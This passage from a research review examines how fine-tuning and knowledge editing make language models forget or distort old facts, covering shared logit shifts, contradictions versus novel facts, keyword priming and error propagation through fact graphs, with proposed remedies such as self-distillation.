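Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this recovery in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. For example, the people in A might come from one set of cities and those in B from another. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though no one from A reappeared, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both lists, recall only declined slowly.

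Their account uses the same ingredients as Ren and Sutherland's formula. All questions about hometowns have similar wording, so their keys share a component of strength α. Since any two keys overlap by about α, training on the new facts moves all the old vectors together:

rate of change of each old vector = −α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

If the new answers all come from one list, their errors point in the same direction and the average is large, but the errors mostly cancel if the answers come from both lists.

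Suppose that for an old fact, the model assigns a logit of 6 to the correct city, 2 to another city on the same list, and 3 to a city on B's list. A shift that adds 4 to the logit of every city on B's list raises the 3 to 7, so the model gives the wrong answer. But the correct city's logit is still 4 higher than that of the other city on its own list, and subtracting the shift restores the right answer.

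The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length. While the shared shift is large, rescaling shrinks the part of the vector that identifies a particular person. This helps early in training, because that part produces wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift interferes, and training reverses it. A simplified model without normalization never recovered the old facts.

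Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact that kept accumulating. Their transformer had no feed-forward layers, and the attention weights that write into the residual stream accounted for most of the shift. The same three phases appeared when they added feed-forward layers, so this kind of forgetting doesn't depend on one type of layer.

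R, the measure from the ring experiments, would not detect a shift of this kind. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so R would be zero even if the model got every answer wrong. (Normalization then pulls the vectors closer together, so R would depend on whether it was measured before or after that step.) So recall can fail without shattering, and a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is not by itself evidence that the structure has broken.

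Palit and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on real facts it already knew. In one run they taught it invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, and in another, real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs. It recovered with further training only in the run with invented people. They think it didn't recover in the product run because a product's type helps predict its type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. They then removed the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also lowered recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model still recalled more of the old ones than the unedited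 model.

Removing one direction per matrix undid most of a broad failure in factual recall, which closely parallels the single-switch account. The slow erosion in the same run fits the diffuse account. However, Palit and colleagues chose new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the old facts they tracked. Training on "The capital of France is Lyon" directly contradicts one particular association, and undoing a shared shift might not repair that association.

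### From small models to large ones

Fine-tuning can also leave the old structure intact but fail to connect new facts to it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance or the angle between them. The models never saw coordinates, but Park could read a world map from their activations. He then fine-tuned a model to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, mixing in original data to prevent forgetting. When the new questions included distances, the invented cities ended up off the map, and errors in reading their positions were nearly ten times as large as with other kinds of question. When Park included the invented cities from the start, they fit the map as well as any others. The new facts were consistent with the old ones, so fine-tuning can produce a disjointed representation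 even when the data doesn't conflict.

None of these fine-tuning studies repeats Nishi and colleagues' experiment using gradient descent on a false fact, so it is unclear whether ordinary training would break the rings. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits mainly changed activations from the edited layer onward, while fine-tuning affected a broader range of layers, so fine-tuning may not break the rings in the same way. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites shattering as evidence that edits distort a model's geometry, and assumes that a stable edit must leave the main directions of the model's representations roughly in place.

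The other difference is capacity. The ring model stores very many facts in very few dimensions, and Hu and colleagues found less overlap between facts in larger models. *Forgetting in Language Models* argues that a model with enough capacity should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data. The loss of three quarters of all facts after one edit is therefore probably specific to very small models. The finding that edits to more distant answers do more harm has better support, because it also held for the months in Llama. Clemente and colleagues compared equal numbers of conflicting and novel facts in the same model, GPT-2, but the ring and biography experiments made no such comparison.

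## Contradicting a known fact compared with adding a new one

Clemente and colleagues made this comparison by training GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, in stages. They took their facts from CounterFact, a collection of short statements that each have a true and a false completion. The model first learned 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones. In the conflicting condition, a further stage taught it a different answer for each of those 1,000. The original 2,000 facts served as the test of retention. They were unrelated to the other 1,000, so any loss among them was a side effect of the later training.

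The model still got about 93% of the old facts right after full fine-tuning on the new facts, but only 18% after full fine-tuning on the contradictions. Changing 1,000 answers had made it lose about 1,500 others. It gave the new answer to 99% of questions that used the training wording, but to only 44% of paraphrased questions.

The contradictions concerned the same subjects as the novel facts, so the choice of subjects can't explain the gap. The order of the stages might explain a little of it, because the contradictions came after an extra round of training. A better control would have used a second batch of 1,000 novel facts in the last stage. But the first batch caused a drop of only a few points, so a second is unlikely to cause a drop of 75. GPT-2 had learned the contradicted facts in the previous stage of the experiment, not in pretraining, and facts that appear thousands of times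 in pretraining data could behave differently.

### Updating only the neurons that old facts use least

If new facts do damage by overwriting weights that old facts depend on, confining the update to other weights should prevent that damage. While GPT-2 learned the 2,000 old facts, Clemente and colleagues added up the gradients at each neuron. A neuron here is one output of a matrix in an attention or feed-forward block, and GPT-2 small has about 83,000 of them. They called the neurons with the largest accumulated gradients "stubborn" and those with the smallest "plastic". They then repeated the experiment, updating only a chosen group of neurons.

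When the new facts were novel, accuracy on the old facts stayed above 98% if only plastic neurons were updated, even 20,000 of them. Updating randomly chosen neurons preserved the old facts about as well, and updating stubborn neurons did slightly worse. However, the plastic neurons were poor at learning. In a related test on a fresh model, training 8,000 neurons that had been highly active while another model learned a separate set of facts gave nearly 100% accuracy on new facts, while training 8,000 little-used neurons gave about 40%.

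With contradictions, the plan failed. The table shows accuracy after training, with 8,000 neurons in each restricted update.

| Contradictions | Neurons updated | Old facts | New answers | New answers, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 11% | 100% | 58% |
| 10 | Stubborn | 62% | 97% | 54% |
| 10 | Plastic | 91% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | All | 24% | 100% | 43% |
| 100 | Stubborn | 53% | 94% | 40% |
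| 100 | Plastic | 43% | 6% | 3% |
| 1,000 | All | 18% | 99% | 44% |
| 1,000 | Stubborn | 20% | 100% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Plastic | 22% | 28% | 7% |

When Clemente and colleagues raised the number of plastic neurons to 20,000, the model learned nearly all of the 1,000 contradictions but kept only 8% of the old facts, fewer than it kept under full fine-tuning.

The theory of gradient steps suggests an explanation. Plastic neurons are those where a small change barely affects the answers to old questions, so a new fact can be added there safely. A contradiction also has to override the old answer, which the stubborn neurons still produce at full strength, so the plastic neurons must contribute much more to outweigh it. The gradient only measures the effect of small changes, so changing a neuron a lot may do a lot of harm even if its gradient on the old questions is small.

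This explanation is a conjecture, because Clemente and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved in each condition, which would test it directly. Their results do rule out a simpler explanation, that difficulty learning the new data is enough to cause the damage. Small groups of plastic neurons also learned novel facts poorly, yet the old facts survived.

When only a few facts are contradicted, choosing which neurons change can preserve most old facts, so the claim that conflicting updates are destructive whichever neurons change is also too strong. With ten contradictions and 20,000 plastic neurons, the model learned 75% of the new answers and kept 74% of the old facts, while full fine-tuning kept only 11% of the old facts. ROME and MEMIT, the editing methods from the ring experiments, also kept most old facts (89% and 96%), but mainly because they changed so little. ROME learned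 24% of the new answers and MEMIT learned none.

The number of contradictions hardly mattered under full fine-tuning, where ten did at least as much damage as 1,000. Clemente and colleagues write that fewer contradictions do less harm, but their figures support this only for the restricted updates. Perhaps training repeatedly on any ten sentences, at the high learning rate they chose for this model, does damage regardless of content. They report no run on ten new facts, so the result for ten contradictions is weaker evidence about the effect of conflict than the result for 1,000.

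They repeated the 1,000-fact comparison in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. Novel facts did even less damage there, though they warn that this may be misleading because 2,000 facts are a much smaller share of what the larger model knows. Contradictions again destroyed much of the old knowledge, even when the model failed to learn the new answers. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, showed the same tendency.

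### Detecting a conflict before training

A developer who could recognise contradictions in advance could keep them out of the training data. The classifier with 94.7% accuracy on pretrained GPT-2 needs a gradient for each candidate fact, which a developer can compute without changing any weights. On a model already fine-tuned on the familiar facts, accuracy rose to 99.5%. Using only gradients or only activations gave about 91% on the pretrained model, so each contains some information the other lacks.

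Detection doesn't require access to the model's internals. Clemente and colleagues also trained classifiers on output probabilities, and these reached 85% accuracy using only the probabilities of the statement's last few tokens. Adding the model's top 100 alternatives and the shape of the whole distribution raised accuracy to 98%. This makes sense, since a model's predictions show whether it has a settled answer and what that answer is.

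The test was easy, though. GPT-3.5 wrote the novel facts, including one about a "Floating Academia of Zephyria", and every statement was short and had a single answer. Contradictions in ordinary training data are often implicit or spread over several sentences. Filtering also doesn't help when the new fact is correct and the model has to learn it. For that case, Clemente and colleagues suggest teaching the model to keep both facts, each with its context, such as "before 2024" and "after 2024", but they have not tried it.

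### Novel facts and hallucination

Novel facts did little damage in these experiments but have done more in other settings. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, meaning that it starts to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the finding and looked for its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

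They asked a model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall like this when they trained only on known facts. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, followed the same pattern.

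However, the model may already have had a wrong answer to some of these questions, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment with new people, so conflict may account for some of the 15 points.

Kaplan and colleagues next used invented places, which gave them more control. They considered three explanations for the forgetting:

- Fine-tuning rewards the model for always giving an answer, so it learns to answer without regard to what it knows.
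- The model is running out of room, and new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with old facts whose internal representations are similar.

To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model which country each invented place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million places with blended names, accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell at most 4 points at any scale from a thousand places to a million. This is good evidence for interference, because the first two explanations predict similar damage from both kinds of name.

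They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind were to its representations of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 places of each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
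| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues measured the similarity before training, so training can't have produced it. They ran this test only for facts, but the same kind of test would show whether overlapping features also spread bad behavior.

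### A law of forgetting

Their explanation treats the model as a store of keys and values, like the one that Hu and colleagues used for edits. One small training step on a new subject j changes the logit of an answer y for an old subject h by

η × (answer term) × ρ

where η is the learning rate and ρ is the overlap between the keys of the two subjects. The answer term is positive if y's output vector resembles that of the new answer more than it resembles the average of what the model had predicted. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes "Greece" more likely for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. This is a special case of Ren and Sutherland's formula, with K reduced to the overlap between keys.

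The model forgets an old fact when these pushes together lift a wrong answer above the right one. The pushes from M new facts have a shared part, which fades as the model learns those facts, and a random part, which keeps growing with M. From the random part, Kaplan and colleagues derive

Pr(forget h) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where m is the lead of the right answer's logit over the next best, d is the number of dimensions of the keys, and S is M times the average of ρ². The function g falls as its argument rises. Confidently held facts are therefore safer, and four times as many new facts have the same effect as halving every old fact's lead.

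They describe the law as qualitative: it predicts which of two conditions causes more forgetting, but not how much. It puts the four kinds of name in the right order. It does worse when the number of facts also varies, at least if the measured similarities stand in for ρ. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000, even with perfect overlap. The law therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they cause a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the name-like places. This is probably because the measured similarity includes a component that all subjects share, which would contribute mainly to the part of the push that fades.

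The law also can't easily account for the damage from contradictions. Clemente and colleagues' conflicting and novel facts had the same subjects, so S should be about the same in both conditions. A contradiction needs a larger total change, because the new answer has to make up the old answer's lead before it can build its own. If this doubled the disturbance to other facts, retention would drop from 93% to 77%, still far above the 18% that Clemente and colleagues found. This calculation assumes that all the old facts had the same lead and that g is the tail of a normal distribution.

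Something else must therefore contribute, possibly a shared shift like the one Palit and colleagues found, in which the model wrongly favors a whole group of answers but still has the old facts. CounterFact repeats many answers, such as the names of languages, so 1,000 contradictions could easily push those answers up or down for every subject. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits would show how many of those facts come back, but Clemente and colleagues did not try this. The extra damage from contradictions still has no tested explanation, unlike forgetting after novel facts, for which interference between similar subjects has been tested.

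### Two remedies

When fine-tuning is meant to teach a new skill or format, the model doesn't need to learn the facts in the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts when they trained only its attention layers. Its accuracy on held-out facts was 93%, compared with 78% after standard fine-tuning. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same result as training the whole model.

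When a model must learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first trained on known facts for one epoch and saved a frozen copy of the model, the teacher. They then continued on all the data with an extra penalty for departing from the teacher's output probabilities. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Penalizing changes to the weights did not help. They argue that interference depends on how a weight change affects the outputs, which can't be judged from the size of the change.

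Self-distillation may work less well for contradictions, because the teacher assigns a high probability to the old answer. In a simple version that gives equal weight to fitting the new data and matching the teacher, with no adjustment for temperature, the best compromise is the average of the target and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives Paris 0.90, Lyon 0.06 and Rome 0.04, and the new data gives Lyon as the answer. The student would then give Lyon 0.53 and Paris 0.45. For an invented country where the teacher gave each of three cities one third, the student would give Lyon 0.67 and the other two 0.17 each. Lyon ranks first in both cases, but its lead over Paris is so small that a small disturbance could reverse it. Kaplan and colleagues tested the method only on unknown and invented facts.

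### Why some studies find little damage

Several studies of fine-tuning report much milder effects, especially with LoRA. HackerNoon's *Over Time, LoRA Holds Up Better Than Full Finetuning*, a reprint of 2024 work by Biderman and colleagues, compares how well models keep their general abilities under LoRA and full fine-tuning. At the point where each method had learned the most from programming instructions, the LoRA models scored 0.63 on tests of those abilities and the fully fine-tuned models scored 0.45. For mathematics instructions, the scores were 0.63 and 0.57. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also reported nearly unchanged MMLU scores.

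Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers tested. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, which measures general quality by having a judge model compare answers, the judge preferred the model's answers 50% of the time, up from 39%, but accuracy in recalling held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed this loss. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU can hide losses in another way. A model that now places Milan in Greece will still choose Italy if Greece isn't among the options.

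The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Kaplan and colleagues report a 7.4-point loss in the Alpaca experiment, but they measure it from the highest accuracy that any of their runs reached. The loss from the model's starting accuracy is only 2.5 points. They also measure their 15-point loss from a peak.

Replay could explain some of the difference, since Clemente and colleagues updated their model on contradictions alone. But known facts made up half of the training data in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, and the model still forgot other known facts. Its accuracy was 99% on the known facts in the training data and fell to 78% on the held-out ones. Replay therefore looks more effective than it is if researchers test the same facts they replayed.

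LoRA itself is a less convincing explanation. When Kaplan and colleagues tried it at several ranks, held-out accuracy was close to that of standard fine-tuning and well below the 91% that self-distillation preserved. LoRA may protect general skills better than individual facts, or its advantage may depend on the data. An update that does little damage to other facts can still fail. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), which develops a way to train LoRA on revised facts, reports that standard fine-tuning can make the outdated answer more likely. Ren and Sutherland's experiments suggest how this could happen. Early in training, answers that resembled the target became more likely along with it, and the outdated answer is often the same kind of phrase as the new one.

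Model size is the hardest factor to assess. Larger models have less overlap between facts, and the law of forgetting implies that more dimensions make forgetting rarer, so contradictions may well do less damage in a model with tens of billions of parameters. But GPT-2 XL has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and contradictions still damaged it severely. Clemente and colleagues tested no model larger than GPT-J. To find out whether the effect disappears at larger sizes, researchers would have to fine-tune a large model on equal numbers of novel and conflicting facts about the same subjects, then test it on specific facts that are in neither set.

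## Which other facts and words change after an update

When an update damages a model's other knowledge, it affects some facts more than others. To find out where the changes occur, some researchers train a model on one strange text and check whether words from that text appear in other contexts. Others change one fact and then test the model on facts linked to it.

### How long a strange fact lasts

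Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five short paragraphs that contradict common knowledge. One claims that mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on a space toilet. Each paragraph has four to six keywords, such as "Uranus" and "79", in places where they make no sense. For comparison, the researchers wrote a mundane version of each paragraph that used the same keywords sensibly, and a jumbled version with the words in random order. They inserted one text at a time, in many wordings, while fine-tuning Google's PaLM 8B on ordinary instructions.

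After 200 presentations of a conflicting paragraph, the model still predicted many of its keywords 10,000 training steps later without having seen it again. (Sun and colleagues report "tens of thousands" of steps in their abstract, but the results they describe cover about 10,000 after the last presentation.) Even after only ten presentations, the model retained some keywords. The model forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner.

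The conflicting paragraphs also affected unrelated answers. After learning about the mammals from Uranus, the model used "79" for how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. The mundane and jumbled versions caused significantly less of this priming. The jumbled version is the more informative control because its keywords are also out of place. Surprise alone therefore can't explain the difference. Perhaps scrambled text is too unlike an ordinary question for the two to share many gradients. With only five facts, the researchers could not work out which property of a text matters most.

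### Measuring priming

In a later, larger study, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,320 texts called Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colors, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from true statements to fantastical stories, falsehoods and scrambled words. The researchers ran a separate experiment for each text, placing it in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches alongside seven ordinary examples.

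They then gave the model a set of unfinished sentences on the same theme as the keyword. The priming score is

S = average over test sentences of [ P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword) ]

where P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the keyword as the next word, before and after training. A score of 1 means no change on average. If the probability of a keyword rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 on one sentence and from 0.0002 to 0.02 on another, the ratios are 200 and 100, and the score is 150. The same ratio computed on the training text itself is the memorization score.

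One text begins with hurricanes and ends with the claim that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin. It wrote, for example, that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Some of these answers replaced ones the model had given with high confidence before, such as gray for sand. The probability of "vermilion" rose much less in sentences about countries or jobs.

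The score is a ratio, so it can be high even when the model is unlikely to use the word. A rise in probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 is a hundredfold increase, but the word remains very rare. Sun and colleagues therefore also sampled completions, and found that the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher.

### Predicting priming before training

Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The keyword's probability in its original context best predicted priming. Texts caused very little priming unless this probability was below about 10⁻³. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama, and during both fine-tuning and continued pretraining.

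The design of Outlandish largely rules out the possibility that this correlation arises only because a rare word's probability has more room to multiply. All 110 texts for "vermilion", for example, share the same test sentences and therefore the same starting probabilities. The correlation still appears when only the texts for a single keyword are compared.

The relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, even when the text was in just one of every 20 batches. It was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

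Like the loss, the threshold doesn't distinguish conflicting data from novel data. It is also hard to derive from the size of the first gradient step, which is almost the same for any improbable keyword. The total change needed varies much more. To reach a probability of one half, the keyword's logit has to rise relative to the alternatives by 4.6 if the probability starts at 0.01, and by 11.5 if it starts at 0.00001.

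Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that surprising texts prime more because learning them takes a larger change to the model. If so, priming should rise with memorization. Over the first five training steps, the two rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers write that the mechanism is still unknown.

### Reducing priming

To test whether a low keyword probability causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to make their keywords more probable. For example, one text claims that the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, a color "more accurately described as vermilion", which makes the keyword "vermilion" less surprising. They applied this "stepping-stone" method to the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in total. The median priming score fell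 by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original texts.

Priming scores might have fallen somewhat on a second run anyway, because the researchers had picked the most extreme texts. But plain rewording and adding the claim's consequences both reduced priming less, so the stepping stones probably had an effect of their own. It is unclear whether the stepping stones reduced the spread or moved it to another word, because the score only counts "vermilion". A model that now describes sand as red-orange would appear to have improved.

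Their other method changes the update instead of the text. After training, they reversed the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. This reduced median priming by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama, and left memorization largely intact. They found the method by accident and can't explain why it works. The result suggests that a model can learn a text without spreading its keyword, because the two effects depend on partly different weight changes. But 8% of a two-billion-weight model is 160 million weights, so the result doesn't trace priming to one small part of the model.

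In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues had used nearly the opposite procedure to erase a fact. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the weight changes. The model forgot the conflicting fact but continued to learn its main task. In the 2025 study, keeping only the largest 15% preserved both the fact and the priming. The outcomes probably differ because of how often the text containing the fact appeared. It was in every batch in 2025 but came up at most once in about 25 steps in 2024, so the main task would have produced most of the large changes in the earlier experiment.

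### Tracing damage through a graph of facts

Outlandish shows where a new word turns up, but not which old facts the model loses. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies these losses using FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept those they could verify against the database Wikidata. They included only questions with one main answer, so that a different answer would normally be an error.

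Two facts are neighbors in the graph if they share an entity. Suppose the update concerns the capital of France, which is Paris. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is then one hop away, and the name of the tower's architect is two hops away. The flip rate at hop distance d is

flip rate = (facts that become wrong) / (facts that were right before the update)

Zhang and colleagues tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five hops, using the same wording before and after the update.

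The researchers used four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each update replaced a true answer, such as Paris, with a plausible false one, such as Lyon. The training data for one update contained 150 questions that taught the false answer, 400 questions about distant facts and 100 from other domains. They trained with LoRA on two of the matrices in each attention layer.

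The updates damaged answers at all five distances. Across nearly 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a tested fact, 36% of previously correct answers became wrong. The rate was 38% for the 2B model, 52% for the 9B model, 34% for the 27B model and 21% for Gemma. In these pooled figures, both of the largest models had lower rates than the smallest, although Zhang and colleagues describe the smallest as the most resistant.

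### Flips without a control

Zhang and colleagues do not report a control run without conflicting data, such as teaching the model the true answer, Paris, in the same 150 forms, or training it only on the 500 questions unrelated to the target. Some of the flips may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the contradiction. The choice of control facts would matter too. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on popular facts improved a model's accuracy and fine-tuning on unpopular ones reduced it.

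The general effect appears to be large. In an experiment with 30 updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate fell only from 94% at one hop to 75% at five hops. It would probably fall more steeply if the contradiction were spreading from fact to fact. The researchers also trained models on 100 false facts from CounterFact and tested them on questions that shared no entity with those facts. The flip rate was still 90% for Qwen3.5-9B and 77% for Gemma. With another set of 100 false facts, MQuAKE-CF, it was 90% for Qwen3.5-9B but only 9% for Gemma. The researchers don't explain this difference.

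They prepared 50 unrelated questions to detect a general collapse but give no scores for them. The scoring could also inflate the flip rate, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected name or a listed alias. A model that merely started phrasing its answers differently could appear to have lost the fact.

### Facts with popular answers

Comparing facts within the same run is more reliable, because any general damage affects all of them. Zhang and colleagues define a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph that have the same answer. "United States" is the most common answer. In all four models, facts with common answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the updated fact itself had a rare answer.

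A fact with a popular answer isn't necessarily one the model has learned well, so this result may not contradict the law of forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues derived, in which confidently held facts are less likely to be forgotten. For example, a model may correctly answer that an obscure company is based in the United States because most companies in its training data are. The answer counts as correct before the update, though the model may have learned nothing about the company. If fine-tuning then changes the model's default guess, its answer changes too. Repeating each question with different examples in the prompt, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would show how much of the popularity effect comes from lost knowledge.

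Zhang and colleagues also conclude that updates to popular facts do more damage elsewhere, which is consistent with earlier work. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) reports catastrophic side effects from deleting facts about popular entities in a model trained on an artificial graph, and *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the links between facts make popular knowledge harder to edit. The evidence in FACTPROP is mixed. Zhang and colleagues say the pattern is clearest in Qwen3.5-9B, but in their experiment with 30 updates to that model, the flip rate averaged 80.5% after updates to popular facts and 85.1% after updates to rare ones. With ten updates in each group, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support their claim.

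### Similar names and shifted attention

A model might also confuse entities with similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps. To check, Zhang and colleagues scored how similar the updated entity's name was in spelling to each tested entity's name, from 0 (entirely different) to 1 (identical).

| Similarity of names | Share of pairs | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
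| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Facts with nearly identical names are at real risk of flipping, but they account for only 1.4% of all flips. The correlation between similarity and flipping was 0.05 overall and essentially zero among facts at the same distance from the same update.

This rules out similar spelling as the main cause, but not similar meaning, since words like "car" and "automobile" can share a meaning with little spelling in common. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, the similarity of a model's internal representations predicted how much it forgot. For FACTPROP, the only evidence about meaning is indirect and comes from attempts to prevent the damage.

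To look for a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly three of the models attended to the entity in a question as they began to answer, before and after updates to popular and rare facts. At one hop, attention changed more after updates to popular facts. The change was 0.42 compared with 0.19 in Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.14 compared with 0.10 in Gemma, on a scale that adjusts for the length of the entity's name. At greater distances, the type of update that caused the larger change varied, and in the smallest model it was usually updates to rare facts. Zhang and colleagues don't present this as proof of a cause. Some change was to be expected because LoRA modified the attention layers directly.

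### Protecting popular facts

If popular facts are the most likely to change, rehearsing them during training should help. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities on 100 questions, similar to Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation. The questions came from parts of the graph with no path to the tested facts. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

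| Questions in the penalty | One hop | Five hops | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Rare answers | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% |
| Popular answers | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

Popular questions worked best, and as few as five of them helped, but more than two thirds of the facts still flipped. Rare questions worked better overall than random ones, though they should have come last if popularity were all that mattered.

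Rehearsing popular questions also gave the lowest flip rates in the tests with 100 false facts. In Gemma, it reduced the flip rate on CounterFact from 77% to 56%, while rehearsing the questions closest in meaning to the updates left it at 78%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the closest questions helped, but less than popular ones. Similarity to the update is therefore not enough to identify the facts most worth protecting.

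### True facts that make false ones more damaging

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) found in *RESTOR* that mixing true statements with false ones increased the damage to a model's knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about a well-known person, and trained Llama 3 8B on them with LoRA. In other versions, each passage also contained true facts about unrelated entities, such as countries and historical places. They tested the model with questions about 50 people. It answered 65.8% correctly before training on the passages.

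| True facts per passage | Average length in tokens | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 124 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 180 | 49.4% |
| 15 | 233 | 50.4% |
| 20 | 283 | 45.7% |
| 25 | 326 | 44.5% |

Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the added context makes the corruption more effective by making the passages longer and more varied. Their comparison can't separate length from content, because the passages with the most true facts were seven times as long as those with none. Training on true facts alone would show how much damage the extra text does by itself. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because in another of their experiments, training for the same number of epochs on passages with 20 true facts left accuracy at 58.4% instead of 45.7%.

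In a further test, Rezaei and colleagues trained the model on passages containing false facts about only 25 of the 50 people. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 48.7% for those people, and from 65.0% to 50.3% for the other 25. They conclude that the training mainly corrupted relations, such as a person's occupation or award, rather than facts about particular people. In their examples, corrupted models give "musician" as the occupation of both Nelson Mandela and Aaron Burr.

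Much of the lost knowledge was still in the model. Negative preference optimization is an unlearning method that trains the model against the false text, with weaker updates as that text becomes unlikely. It raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.9% without using any correct facts about these people, similar to the recovery Palit and colleagues achieved by removing a shared shift. But the method failed when Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the training data differently, by swapping the names of five people into thousands of Wikipedia passages about others. Accuracy for those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method they tried raised it above 32.4%.

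The *RESTOR* and Outlandish results suggest that an update spreads to questions that call for the same kind of answer, even when their subjects are unrelated. Questions about joy, sand and polluted water, for example, all ask for a color. The popularity effect may partly have the same cause, because the most popular answers probably come mostly from a few relations, such as the country of a city or company. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate popularity from relation. If relation matters more, replacing Paris with Lyon as the capital of France should distort the model's answers about the capitals of distant countries more than its answers about other facts about France.

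## Wrong answers in training and misaligned behaviour elsewhere

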